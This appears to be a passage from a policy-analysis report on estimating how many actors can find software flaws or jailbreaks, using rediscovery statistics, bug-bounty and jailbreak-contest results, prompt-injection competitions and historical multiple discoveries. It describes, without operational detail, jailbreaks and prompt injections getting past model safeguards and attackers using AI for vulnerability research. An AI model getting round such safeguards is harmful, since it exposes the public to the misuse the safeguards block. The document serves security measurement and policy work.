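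When attackers and defenders tend to find different kinds of flaws, the overlap between their finds can be misleadingly small. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are useful to attackers, who have found 50 of them. Defenders find 12% of the other 900 flaws but only 2% of the useful ones, for a total of 108 plus two, or 110. On average, one of those 110 is also among the attackers' 50, an overlap of 0.9%. Even if every attack came to light, applying that percentage to all 1,000 flaws would imply that attackers held about nine flaws instead of 50.

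A fair sample of all 1,000 flaws would give the correct share, 5%, but the wrong number of attackers. If each attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, a 5% share implies one attacker. But the attackers searched only for useful flaws and found half of them, which would take about 14 attackers if each had a 5% chance of finding any given useful flaw. The analyst therefore has to know which flaws attackers want before counting the overlap.

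The list of exploited flaws also counts flaws rather than groups. SecurityWeek notes that attacks on phones often combine three or more flaws for one purpose. The five zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange email server on Project Zero's 2021 list came from only two campaigns. Treating them as five separate signs of capable attackers would overstate the evidence.

### When nobody sees an attack

Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws and nobody discovers that attackers were using any of them. The share of flaws observed in use by attackers is then below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If every use came to light, attackers would hold at most about 0.3% of the flaws. If d, the chance that a use comes to light, is 10%, the limit rises to about 3%, and if d is 1%, it rises to about 30%. The limit is also about 30% if defenders find only 100 flaws and d is 10%.

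Finding no attacks is therefore informative only where attacks are easy to see. Criminals who attack every vulnerable website are likely to hit a decoy or a customer of a security company, so finding no earlier attacks on thousands of AI-found website flaws would be fair evidence that few such criminals had found and used them. The same result for flaws in phone software would provide almost no evidence about intelligence services.

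Trends are also hard to interpret. Garrity reports that about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, while the number of published flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months. He concludes that AI-assisted discovery has had a real but modest effect so far. The figures are evidence against a sudden wave of visible attacks, but most of them cover attackers' use of public flaws, and evidence of exploitation often appears late.

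The number of zero-days that attackers use can stay flat even if many more people can find them. Google's 2023 review explains that attackers need fewer zero-days when defenders are slow to detect the ones in use, or when simpler methods such as fraudulent emails work. The number could also rise without any new attackers. Geenens argues that frequent rediscovery makes it riskier to hold a flaw in reserve, because somebody else may report it first. Attackers would therefore use their flaws sooner, and more of those flaws would become known. An analyst who kept using last year's d would mistake this increase for growth in the number of attackers.

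### The minimum number of capable actors

The number of people who report flaws sets a minimum on how many actors can find them. If 30 unconnected people each repeatedly find and report serious flaws in a browser, then at least 30 actors can do so, and any silent ones only add to the total. The analyst does not need to estimate p for this, but does need to count colleagues, or one person's several pseudonyms, as a single actor and leave out anyone who worked from someone else's fix.

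A minimum is most useful when a decision depends on a low threshold. One independent report is enough to disprove the claim that "nobody but us" can find a particular flaw. Any agency can check its own secrets this way, much as RAND did with a private group's stockpile. However, a year without a report doesn't show that no rival has the flaw.

An agency's risk of losing a flaw is at least the chance that someone else reports it, which is 53% if the average flaw has 0.76 finders who report. The loss is the same whoever reports it, so the agency doesn't need to know whether the reporters resemble attackers.

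A maintainer setting an embargo needs to know the ratio of attackers to reporters, because extra reporters take up the maintainer's time but don't attack anyone. If all are equally skilled, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is about 7% when there is one attacker for every ten reporters, and 53% when there are as many attackers as reporters. The maintainer can't tell from the number of reporters which of these is closer to the truth.

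A minimum count of hostile actors can include only attackers whom somebody has identified. Google's May report adds several that are at least trying to use AI to find or exploit flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. Another group, UNC2814, told Google's Gemini model to act as a security expert and examine the software in routers. Google can see such requests only when they go through its own service.

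If one person shows that a downloadable model can repeatedly find serious flaws for a few dollars, anyone with the model, the same instructions and a similar computer can probably do the same. This one report sets the minimum at one person, but the cost and availability of the tools give a better estimate of how many others could do it.

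## Jailbreaks found by several people at once

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, but people who use one through its developer's service have to get past them. They can do this with a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the model to do something its developer tried to prevent through training or filters. If many people separately find jailbreaks for the same model, many people can probably use the capabilities its safeguards are meant to block.

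Rediscovered jailbreaks are a different kind of evidence from rediscovered software flaws. Finding a hard software flaw requires the dangerous capability, so each discovery shows that someone used it. A jailbreak shows only that someone gained access to an ability the model already had, and they may have been able to get the same ability elsewhere.

Anthropic and the US government faced this question in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later the government put export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the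 same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, a hundred people repeating Amazon's method would each have got past part of the safeguards without gaining an ability unique to Fable 5.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. Some people who get past a model's safeguards therefore reach a much weaker model.

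### Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same

Maintainers can usually tell whether two reports describe the same software flaw by looking at the code they would change to fix it. Anthropic applies this rule in the bounty programme for its own software, paying once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Jailbreaks have no line of code to compare. Two people can follow the same plan in different words, or add a step to it, and it is not obvious when a variation should count as a separate jailbreak.

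Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had to decide when two attacks in a public competition counted as the same. Contestants attacked AI agents with prompt injections, instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email. These differ from jailbreaks because the victim is usually the agent's own user, but they are just as hard to match. The researchers first removed only exact copies, so changing one comma was enough to make a new attack. They also counted the same text again if it worked on another model or task. This left 8,648 successful attacks. They then had an AI model label the strategies in every submission, sorted the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 strategies.

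The choice of rule can change an estimate enormously. In this invented example, 20 people each submit one successful jailbreak, and an analyst groups the same 20 submissions in three ways:

| What counts as the same jailbreak | Different jailbreaks | Found by more than one person | Rediscovery rate | Average finders (λ) | Searchers if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | 18 | 2 | 11% | 0.23 | 23 |
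| The same sequence of steps | 12 | 5 | 42% | 1.0 | 100 |
| The same broad strategy | 6 | 5 | 83% | 2.9 | 290 |

The estimates run from 23 people to 290 because the analyst used the same p, the chance that one searcher finds a given jailbreak, in every row. But p changes with how the jailbreaks are grouped, as does λ, the mean number of finders per jailbreak. The simple Poisson model implies about 87 jailbreaks in the first row, 19 in the second and six in the third, including those nobody found. Each person found one, so p is about 1%, 5% and 16% in the three rows. Dividing each row's λ by its own p gives roughly 20 people every time, which is the correct number.

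Coarse and fine groupings can therefore both work, provided the analyst measures p and the repeats by the same rule. Published studies make this difficult because their rules can differ. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition on the same platform, both looked for families of similar attacks. They used the same program to turn each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The earlier study linked attacks that scored above 0.9 and the later one linked those above 0.8, so an analyst who took p from one and repeats from the other would be mixing two definitions of a family.

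Developers could also test whether one fix stops both jailbreaks, which is the nearest equivalent to comparing lines of code. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a separate AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A fix that broad may stop several unrelated jailbreaks, which the developer would then count as one.

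### What challenges and bounties have counted

A contest with a fixed target avoids much of the matching problem, because the organisers can count successful players without comparing their methods. In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a ten-day contest of 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one. About 74 people therefore beat the same defence, possibly by different methods.

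Anthropic set a harder target for its first large jailbreak bounty: a *universal* jailbreak, one approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 405 people were invited and estimates that 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so jailbreak targets vary in difficulty much as software flaws do.

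Two approaches dominated the most successful reports, and Sharma and colleagues think both mainly exploited the automatic grading. Several people had found the same weakness in the contest's scoring. A count of duplicates would have included their reports, though many of the answers they obtained were probably much less useful than an unprotected model's.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved system to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four participants, one of them a team of two, got detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline.

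This contest had a known number of participants, so it gives a direct estimate of the chance of success. Four out of 339 is 1.2%, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 3%. If 10,000 similar people had tried equally hard, about 30 to 300 would have passed. The true rate may be lower, because a chart caption describes the 339 as people who passed the first question, which suggests the total leaves out anyone who failed it. The contest also told people immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while real attackers would have to find that out by trying to follow the instructions.

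All four passed on the sixth or seventh day. If each had been equally likely to succeed on any day of the week, the chance of this would be about 1 in 150. They may have picked up the same hints, but the timing could also be because the work takes several days or because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* covers later bounties on four systems. It counts "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning jailbreaks that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

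| Programme | People | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 183 active | 113 reports | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public challenge | 339 | More than 300,000 chats | Four passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Cunningham and colleagues, first system | Not given | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk |
| Second system | Not given | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk |
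| Third system | Not given | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk |
| Fourth system | Not given | 198,000 queries | 1 high-risk |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | More than 62,000 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

(The last two rows are mostly prompt injections on many models, so their success rates are not comparable with the others.)

The 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first system could have come from 13 people or from one, and some could be variants of the same idea. Bounties also miss some finders. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

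OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological risks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) each set ten questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, set five and offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer them all with one prompt. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent and private. These announcements invite entries and give no results, and the GPT-5.5 terms put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Paying the full reward only to the first finder also gives a second finder less reason to report the same jailbreak.

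None of these programmes has published how many people independently found the same jailbreak, and neither has Britain's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, which shows that its own experts can get past the safeguards but not how many other people could.

### Copies and rediscoveries

Dziemian and colleagues come closest to counting duplicates. They found five families of very similar attacks that worked on at least three different tasks. Each of the first four families had a single author, and the fifth had nine. The five families contain 117 attacks but at most 13 authors, so counting each attack as a separate person's find would overcount people at least ninefold. The search was designed to find versatile attacks rather than duplicates, so it would have missed an attack that 20 people had used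 on only one task.

The nine people may not have been independent. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants could have converged because they already knew the same techniques. Jailbreaks spread easily as text, and people can often use one just by pasting it.

The institute's own tests show that copying a known attack can save a lot of time. Its report cites a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers describes what is probably the same pair. The team jailbroke the first model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the second took more than seven hours. Some of the difference therefore comes from having a working attack at the start, but these figures don't show how long the first model would have taken without one.

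For a developer worried about access, people who copy a jailbreak matter as much as people who rediscover it. If one person finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, everyone who reads the post can use it until the developer blocks it, so the rediscovery rate would greatly understate how many people have access. But counting the people who copied it would overstate how many could find the next one.

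Collections of known jailbreaks could help to separate rediscovery from copying. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 public entries and 790 hidden ones. A submission that matches a hidden entry is more likely to be a rediscovery than one that matches a public entry, which a stranger could have copied. If people resubmitted 5% of the hidden entries in a year and 30% of the public ones, most of the repeats of public entries would probably be copies. The comparison would be imperfect because 0DIN's customers can see hidden entries early, finders can tell their friends, and the public jailbreaks may be easier to discover. Shared quirks of wording, such as the same spelling mistake, would also point to copying.

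### From one model version to the next

Jailbreaks are less stable than software flaws, which usually stay in a program until somebody changes the faulty code. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

Newer models block many more known jailbreaks. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN, which tries its catalogue of them on each new model, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing. The decline in working old jailbreaks doesn't show that new ones have become equally rare, because vendors use 0DIN's reports to repair their systems and so have had a chance to block the attacks in the catalogue.

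Suppose 50 people independently found the same jailbreak for Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 blocks it. Those 50 people can't jailbreak Fable 5 until they find another method. Some of them probably could find one, but the earlier count doesn't show how many.

Results from a robust model are a better guide to weaker models than results from a weak model are to stronger ones. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' sample worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. Predictions are usually made from an old model to a new one, which is the less reliable direction because developers normally try to make each version harder to jailbreak than the last.

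Comparing bounties across versions is also difficult because successes are rare. Cunningham and colleagues' fourth system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, about a quarter of the first system's. But even at the first system's rate, the fourth system's 198,000 queries would have produced at most one such vulnerability about 12% of the time. The two rates are also hard to compare because Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards by then.

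### Counts that developers could publish

Developers could publish useful duplicate counts without revealing how any jailbreak works. For each model version, they would need to report how many people made a serious attempt, how many succeeded, and how many submitted each distinct jailbreak and when. They would also need to explain what they counted as distinct, show how the figures change under stricter and looser definitions, and mark the jailbreaks that were already public. Programmes that pay only the first finder would also have to record later submissions.

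0DIN probably has some of this information already. Under its "Duplicate Discoveries" rule, people who submit the same jailbreak share the reward, so its staff must decide which submissions match.

The counts would also help rate how serious a jailbreak is. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale that includes "discoverability", meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Five independent submissions within a week would be good evidence for a high score even if the technique hadn't leaked.

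Developers also have an advantage over software maintainers, who never see someone search the code and find nothing, because every attempt to jailbreak a hosted model passes through the developer's systems. A developer can estimate how many people are trying, even if none of them reports anything, by counting the accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers, as Sharma and colleagues did to decide who was active. The count would include researchers and harmless users whose requests look suspicious, and it would miss anyone who arrived with a working jailbreak and never set off a classifier.

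## Simultaneous research results and independent replications

Historians of science have studied repeated discovery for about a century, but they seldom have a record of failed attempts, whereas a company that hosts a model can count the people who try to jailbreak it and fail. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who the inventor is. Someone who infers from two reports of the same software flaw that many people could have found it is reasoning the same way.

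The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries made independently by more than one person "multiples" and those with one finder "singletons". In 1961 he proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered. On this view, most singletons would have been multiples if other scientists had not read the first one's paper and stopped.

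Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also pointed out that we ordinarily know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, which the lists leave out. He wanted to know how many scientists, of what competence, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. These quantities correspond to K, the number of searchers, and p, each searcher's chance of success. He added that one genius is equivalent to a considerable group of lesser scientists, since it takes a group to rediscover everything the genius found. Counting AI developers raises the same problem if one of them is much stronger than the rest.

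### Fitting the doubles and triples

Merton's own list had 264 multiples. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price compared it with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average each apple has one hand on it, and the number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution:

| People who made the discovery | Price's model | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
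| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted the same model to larger collections. He interpreted the fitted mean as Kp, the number of people attempting a discovery multiplied by each person's small chance of making it. If the mean is one, as in Price's model, 37% of possible discoveries go unmade, so Simonton could accept that multiples are common without accepting that discoveries are inevitable.

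The lists contain no singletons, so the mean has to be estimated from the multiples alone. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles is a third of the mean, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles give a mean of 0.85. The ratio of quadruples to triples is a quarter of the mean, and his 17 quadruples give 1.33. The ratio of quintuples to quadruples is a fifth of the mean, and his six quintuples give about 1.8. The estimates rise, as they would if some discoveries attracted far more people than others. If every discovery had the same mean, they would differ only by chance.

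The choice of mean affects how many singletons the model estimates. A mean of 0.85 gives about 460 alongside Merton's multiples, while a mean of 1.4, which reproduces the average number of finders in his list, gives about 220.

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that discoveries are not independent, because news of the first one discourages everyone else. They preferred a model in which each discovery lowers the chance of another. Simonton replied with simulations, some of which included this kind of communication. Several processes produced the same distribution of doubles and triples but implied different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. A good fit therefore can't show which process was at work, as with Link's two models of animal sightings.

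Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined Merton's 264 cases, 1,434 that Simonton had collected, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 that they identified from citations with the help of a language model. In all four sets, a few discoveries had many more finders than the simple Poisson model predicts. Discouragement alone should make such discoveries rarer, so a likelier explanation is that people crowd around certain problems.

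Li and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that breakthroughs come in multiples rather than as singular events, because their collection contains only multiples and so can't show what share of all breakthroughs are multiples. Their citation method also groups papers that displaced the same earlier work, and whoever wrote a later paper in a group may have read the earlier ones.

### How common singletons are

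Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, makes the same complaint about lists of anecdotes and looks instead at studies that start with all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Assuming they were halfway through their projects on average, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project. A study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found that more than one independent team had worked on 2.9% of them. In the Poisson model, this implies a mean of about 0.06 finders per discovery, compared with a mean of 1 in Price's model. Most of that gap probably arises because the lists leave out singletons.

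Counts of published papers err the other way and include too many singletons, because a scientist who has lost a race may never publish. The protein study partly avoids this problem because biologists usually deposit a structure in a confidential database before publication. The database therefore also records teams that finished second, but not teams that gave up halfway.

Important discoveries are more likely to be made by several teams. Proteins that several teams worked out earned an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy calculates that if the chance of rediscovery is 2% to 3% a year, a discovery has a better than even chance of going unrepeated for 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. The value of breaking widely used encryption is widely known, so the 10% rate is the better comparison for a dangerous capability of that kind. Two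 groups achieving it at about the same time would be less surprising than two groups writing the same obscure paper.

Clancy also describes how scientific communities diverge when they lose contact. After the First World War began, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a type of problem that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively before he could ask a Soviet colleague about it. A closed government laboratory could be as capable as open ones and still rarely make the same discoveries, so a lack of overlap is poor evidence that it is behind.

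The rate of independent rediscovery also depends on how fast news travels. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (Lipton, 2011) treats proofs of a theorem as random arrivals, assuming that researchers work in isolation. Suppose somebody would prove a given theorem about once every ten years. If news of the first proof takes a year to reach everyone else, there is roughly a 10% chance that a second person proves it in the meantime. If the news takes a day, the chance is about 0.03%. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes Cook's theorem in computer science, which Leonid Levin proved independently in the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, when news crossed the Soviet border slowly. Two proofs in the same week today would require either a great many people capable of proving the theorem or a common event that prompted both proofs.

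### The replications of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first. It then released GPT-2 in four stages, ordered by size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and kept track of what outsiders could do:

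| Month in 2019 | Version released | OpenAI's account of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many actors could already train a model as capable as this one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Students in Munich and at Brown University had replicated it |

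OpenAI wrote in May that the "evolving replication landscape" had informed its decision about what to release. This is a rare case of a developer openly acting on replications as evidence of spread.

The August count comes from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. It is a minimum and loosely defined, because the company did not list the groups or give the size of each group's model. Nobody had yet publicly released a full-size copy, although several organisations had systems that could train one. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI found the conversations difficult because they involved talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

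*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, November 2019) lists the students in Munich and at Brown, along with four organisations that had similar models: the Allen Institute for AI (with the University of Washington), Hugging Face, AI21 and Salesforce. A strict count of named replications includes only the two student projects, and adding NVIDIA and these four organisations makes seven. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that they had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts".

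One of the two named replications is uncertain. Connor Leahy, the student in Munich, decided not to publish his model after talking to other researchers. Varshney, Keskar and Socher, in *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), wrote that he had "purportedly" reproduced GPT-2, because nobody could check the claim.

The other is well documented. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience of language modelling built a model the same size as GPT-2, using cloud computing worth about $50,000. It predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. The students adapted the Allen Institute's code for its Grover model, kept most of its settings, and collected their training data by following the description in OpenAI's paper. Google donated the computing, as it had for Leahy. OpenAI was struggling that year to find out who was replicating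 its work, but the students tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators with questions and could not reach them.

None of these replications was an independent discovery, but that hardly mattered for OpenAI's decision, because anyone who wanted GPT-2 for spam could read the same paper and adapt the same code. Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could replicate it. Their evidence was the cost and the students' inexperience, rather than the number of replications. The replications could not show who had such a model before February, and they were also poor evidence about governments. Solaiman and colleagues found that less skilled groups were fairly easy to monitor online but that state-backed groups were very hard to monitor.

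### After an announcement

An announcement makes a result easier to reproduce even if the developer keeps the method secret. Other groups learn that the problem can be solved and that a solution is worth funding, and they can stop spending money on approaches that don't resemble the successful one.

Suppose ten laboratories are working on a capability, and each has a 1% chance per month of achieving it independently. Over six months, the expected number of successes is about 0.6. If someone then announces the result and each laboratory's monthly chance rises to 20%, about seven of the ten will have the capability six months later. An analyst who still assumed 1% would infer that more than 120 laboratories had been trying. Announcements also attract newcomers, so the number of laboratories trying (K) may rise along with each one's monthly chance of success (p).

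In January 2025, two Chinese companies published models that reason at length before they answer. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 came out within days of each other. Both teams had used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Both reported good results without some of the more elaborate methods that researchers had expected to need, such as searching a tree of possible reasoning steps or training another model to grade each step.

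Merton would probably have listed this as a double. But OpenAI had announced its reasoning model, o1, the previous September, and had published charts showing that its performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, though not the training method. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore knew what was possible and roughly which approach to try, but had to work out the details. That two teams arrived at similarly simple methods is decent evidence that other laboratories with a strong enough base model could have done the same, but weak evidence about how many would have done so without o1.

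The closeness of the dates adds little evidence. DeepSeek had already previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and both companies published shortly before the Lunar New Year holiday, by which many Chinese companies would want to finish their projects. Google and Alibaba had also released experimental reasoning models by the end of 2024. At least five developers therefore had the capability by late January, whether or not any of them worked independently.

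### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest parallel result of 2026 came from a single model. Scientific American's Hall reported in July, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, that a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in the University of California system had all used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. Because both teams used the same developer's model, their proofs are weak evidence about whether another company's model could have produced one. Open problems in mathematics still look like a good place to find independent rediscoveries by different AI systems, because everybody knows which problems are open and a proof is either right or wrong.

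Two laboratories' systems solving the same open problem within days of each other, without either laboratory knowing of the other's work, would be much stronger evidence. There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math’s hardest problems in days* (2026) describes a dispute over credit between OpenAI and rival researchers that September, but such disputes are not a substitute because they can be about the groundwork as well as about who finished first.

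Contests produce matching results more readily because the organizers set the same problems and date for everyone. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within a few days of each other that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The contest schedule explains the timing, and the identical scores suggest that problems that are hard for one company's model are also hard for another's.

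The number of failed attempts on open problems is usually unknown, as Merton complained. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an exception. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to its model, and counted about 234 of them (63%) as complete solutions. So p, the model's chance of fully solving one of the 4,000 problems, was about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so p evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems.

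With p known, an analyst could learn from the overlap between two laboratories. Suppose a second company had an equally strong model and had tried the same 4,000 problems before OpenAI published. If all the problems were equally hard and the models unrelated, the two would have about 14 complete solutions in common. If the same problems were easy for both, they might share a hundred or more. Either result would help the analyst interpret overlaps elsewhere. Publishing the solutions made this comparison much harder for all 372 problems, since anyone who now solves one may have seen OpenAI's answer.

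Leech and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. There were about ten unsuccessful attempts for every published result. If each of those cost as much as a successful one, the total was closer to $1,000 to $10,000 per published result, which many universities and most governments could afford if they had access to the model.

### Secret discoveries

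The best-known cases of people rediscovering a government's secrets come from cryptography, where the earlier discoveries took years to become public. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people who have never shared a secret key can communicate securely. Academics in the United States found the same methods a few years later. IBM's engineers also discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes to the input alter the output, years before academics did.

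| Method | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Secret disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | 1997 |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | GCHQ, 1974 | 1976 | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | About 1990 | 1994 |

A 1980 list of the organisations capable of inventing public-key cryptography would have left out GCHQ, and whoever compiled it would not have learned of the mistake until 1997. In all three cases the secret discoverer came first, but we know about these cases only because someone eventually disclosed them.

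IBM's engineers knew about differential cryptanalysis when they designed DES, the cipher that became the American standard. They strengthened DES against the attack but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack, they found that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to its design would have made it much weaker. Some years before IBM confirmed it, observers could therefore suspect that the designers had known of the attack. Other organisations that discover a weakness may likewise reveal their knowledge through the systems they hurry to protect.

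The cryptography news of late 2026 might look like a modern example. On 30 November, Anthropic published an unreleased Claude model's results on lattice problems, which underlie much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA warned about unpublished discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic the same week. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, listed the two stories close together.

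The two announcements about AI and encryption, made in the same week, concern different findings, so they are not a rediscovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that Anthropic's lattice work was separate from the unpublished discoveries, which affect cryptography now in use, as The Record reported that December in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The two companies' unpublished discoveries may still be an independent rediscovery if they turn out to concern the same weakness.

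A tally of headlines would have been wrong in other ways too. AIAIAI.FYI attached two earlier updates to its lattice story, so one discovery appeared as three items, and it labelled the story about the unpublished discovery a rumour. It also mentioned that people at an invitation-only meeting at MIT had discussed Anthropic's results in November, before the company announced them. If an attendee or one of their colleagues now reports a similar attack on lattices, it will count as independent only if they can show they began the work before that meeting.

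## What a usable monitoring measurement would need

Bug trackers seldom record whether a second finder started work before hearing of the first. Maintainers keep records in order to fix flaws, and an analyst who wants to count capable actors would need more:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| When each finder found the flaw, as well as when they reported it | A find derived from someone else's fix looks independent |
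| Who each finder is, across pseudonyms and employers | One person with three accounts counts as three |
| Which model and tool each finder used | A hundred users of one model look like evidence of many developers |
| How many people searched and found nothing | The number of searchers can't be separated from their skill |
| One fixed rule for matching reports | Looser matching looks like more rediscovery |
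| A fixed list of target programs | News that draws searchers to one program looks like growth |

The analyst also has to wait the same length of time for a second report of each flaw, because more collisions turn up over a longer wait. In RAND's data, the collision rate rises from under 1% at 90 days to about 40% over fourteen years, as Oyama, Kamba and Ota note in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026).

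The hardest number to get is how many people searched and found nothing, because they have no reason to report it. Companies that host AI models could estimate it by counting the accounts that ask a model to look for flaws in a given program. The analyst would then know K, the number of searchers using those services, and could use how often they find the same flaws to work out p, each searcher's chance of finding a given flaw. That p might then help estimate K for similar programs where it is unknown.

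Small errors in the records can ruin an estimate. When Theodoro duplicated one line in twenty in all three of the AI agents' logs, the 95% intervals contained the true count only 9% of the time, even with exact matching.

### Planted flaws

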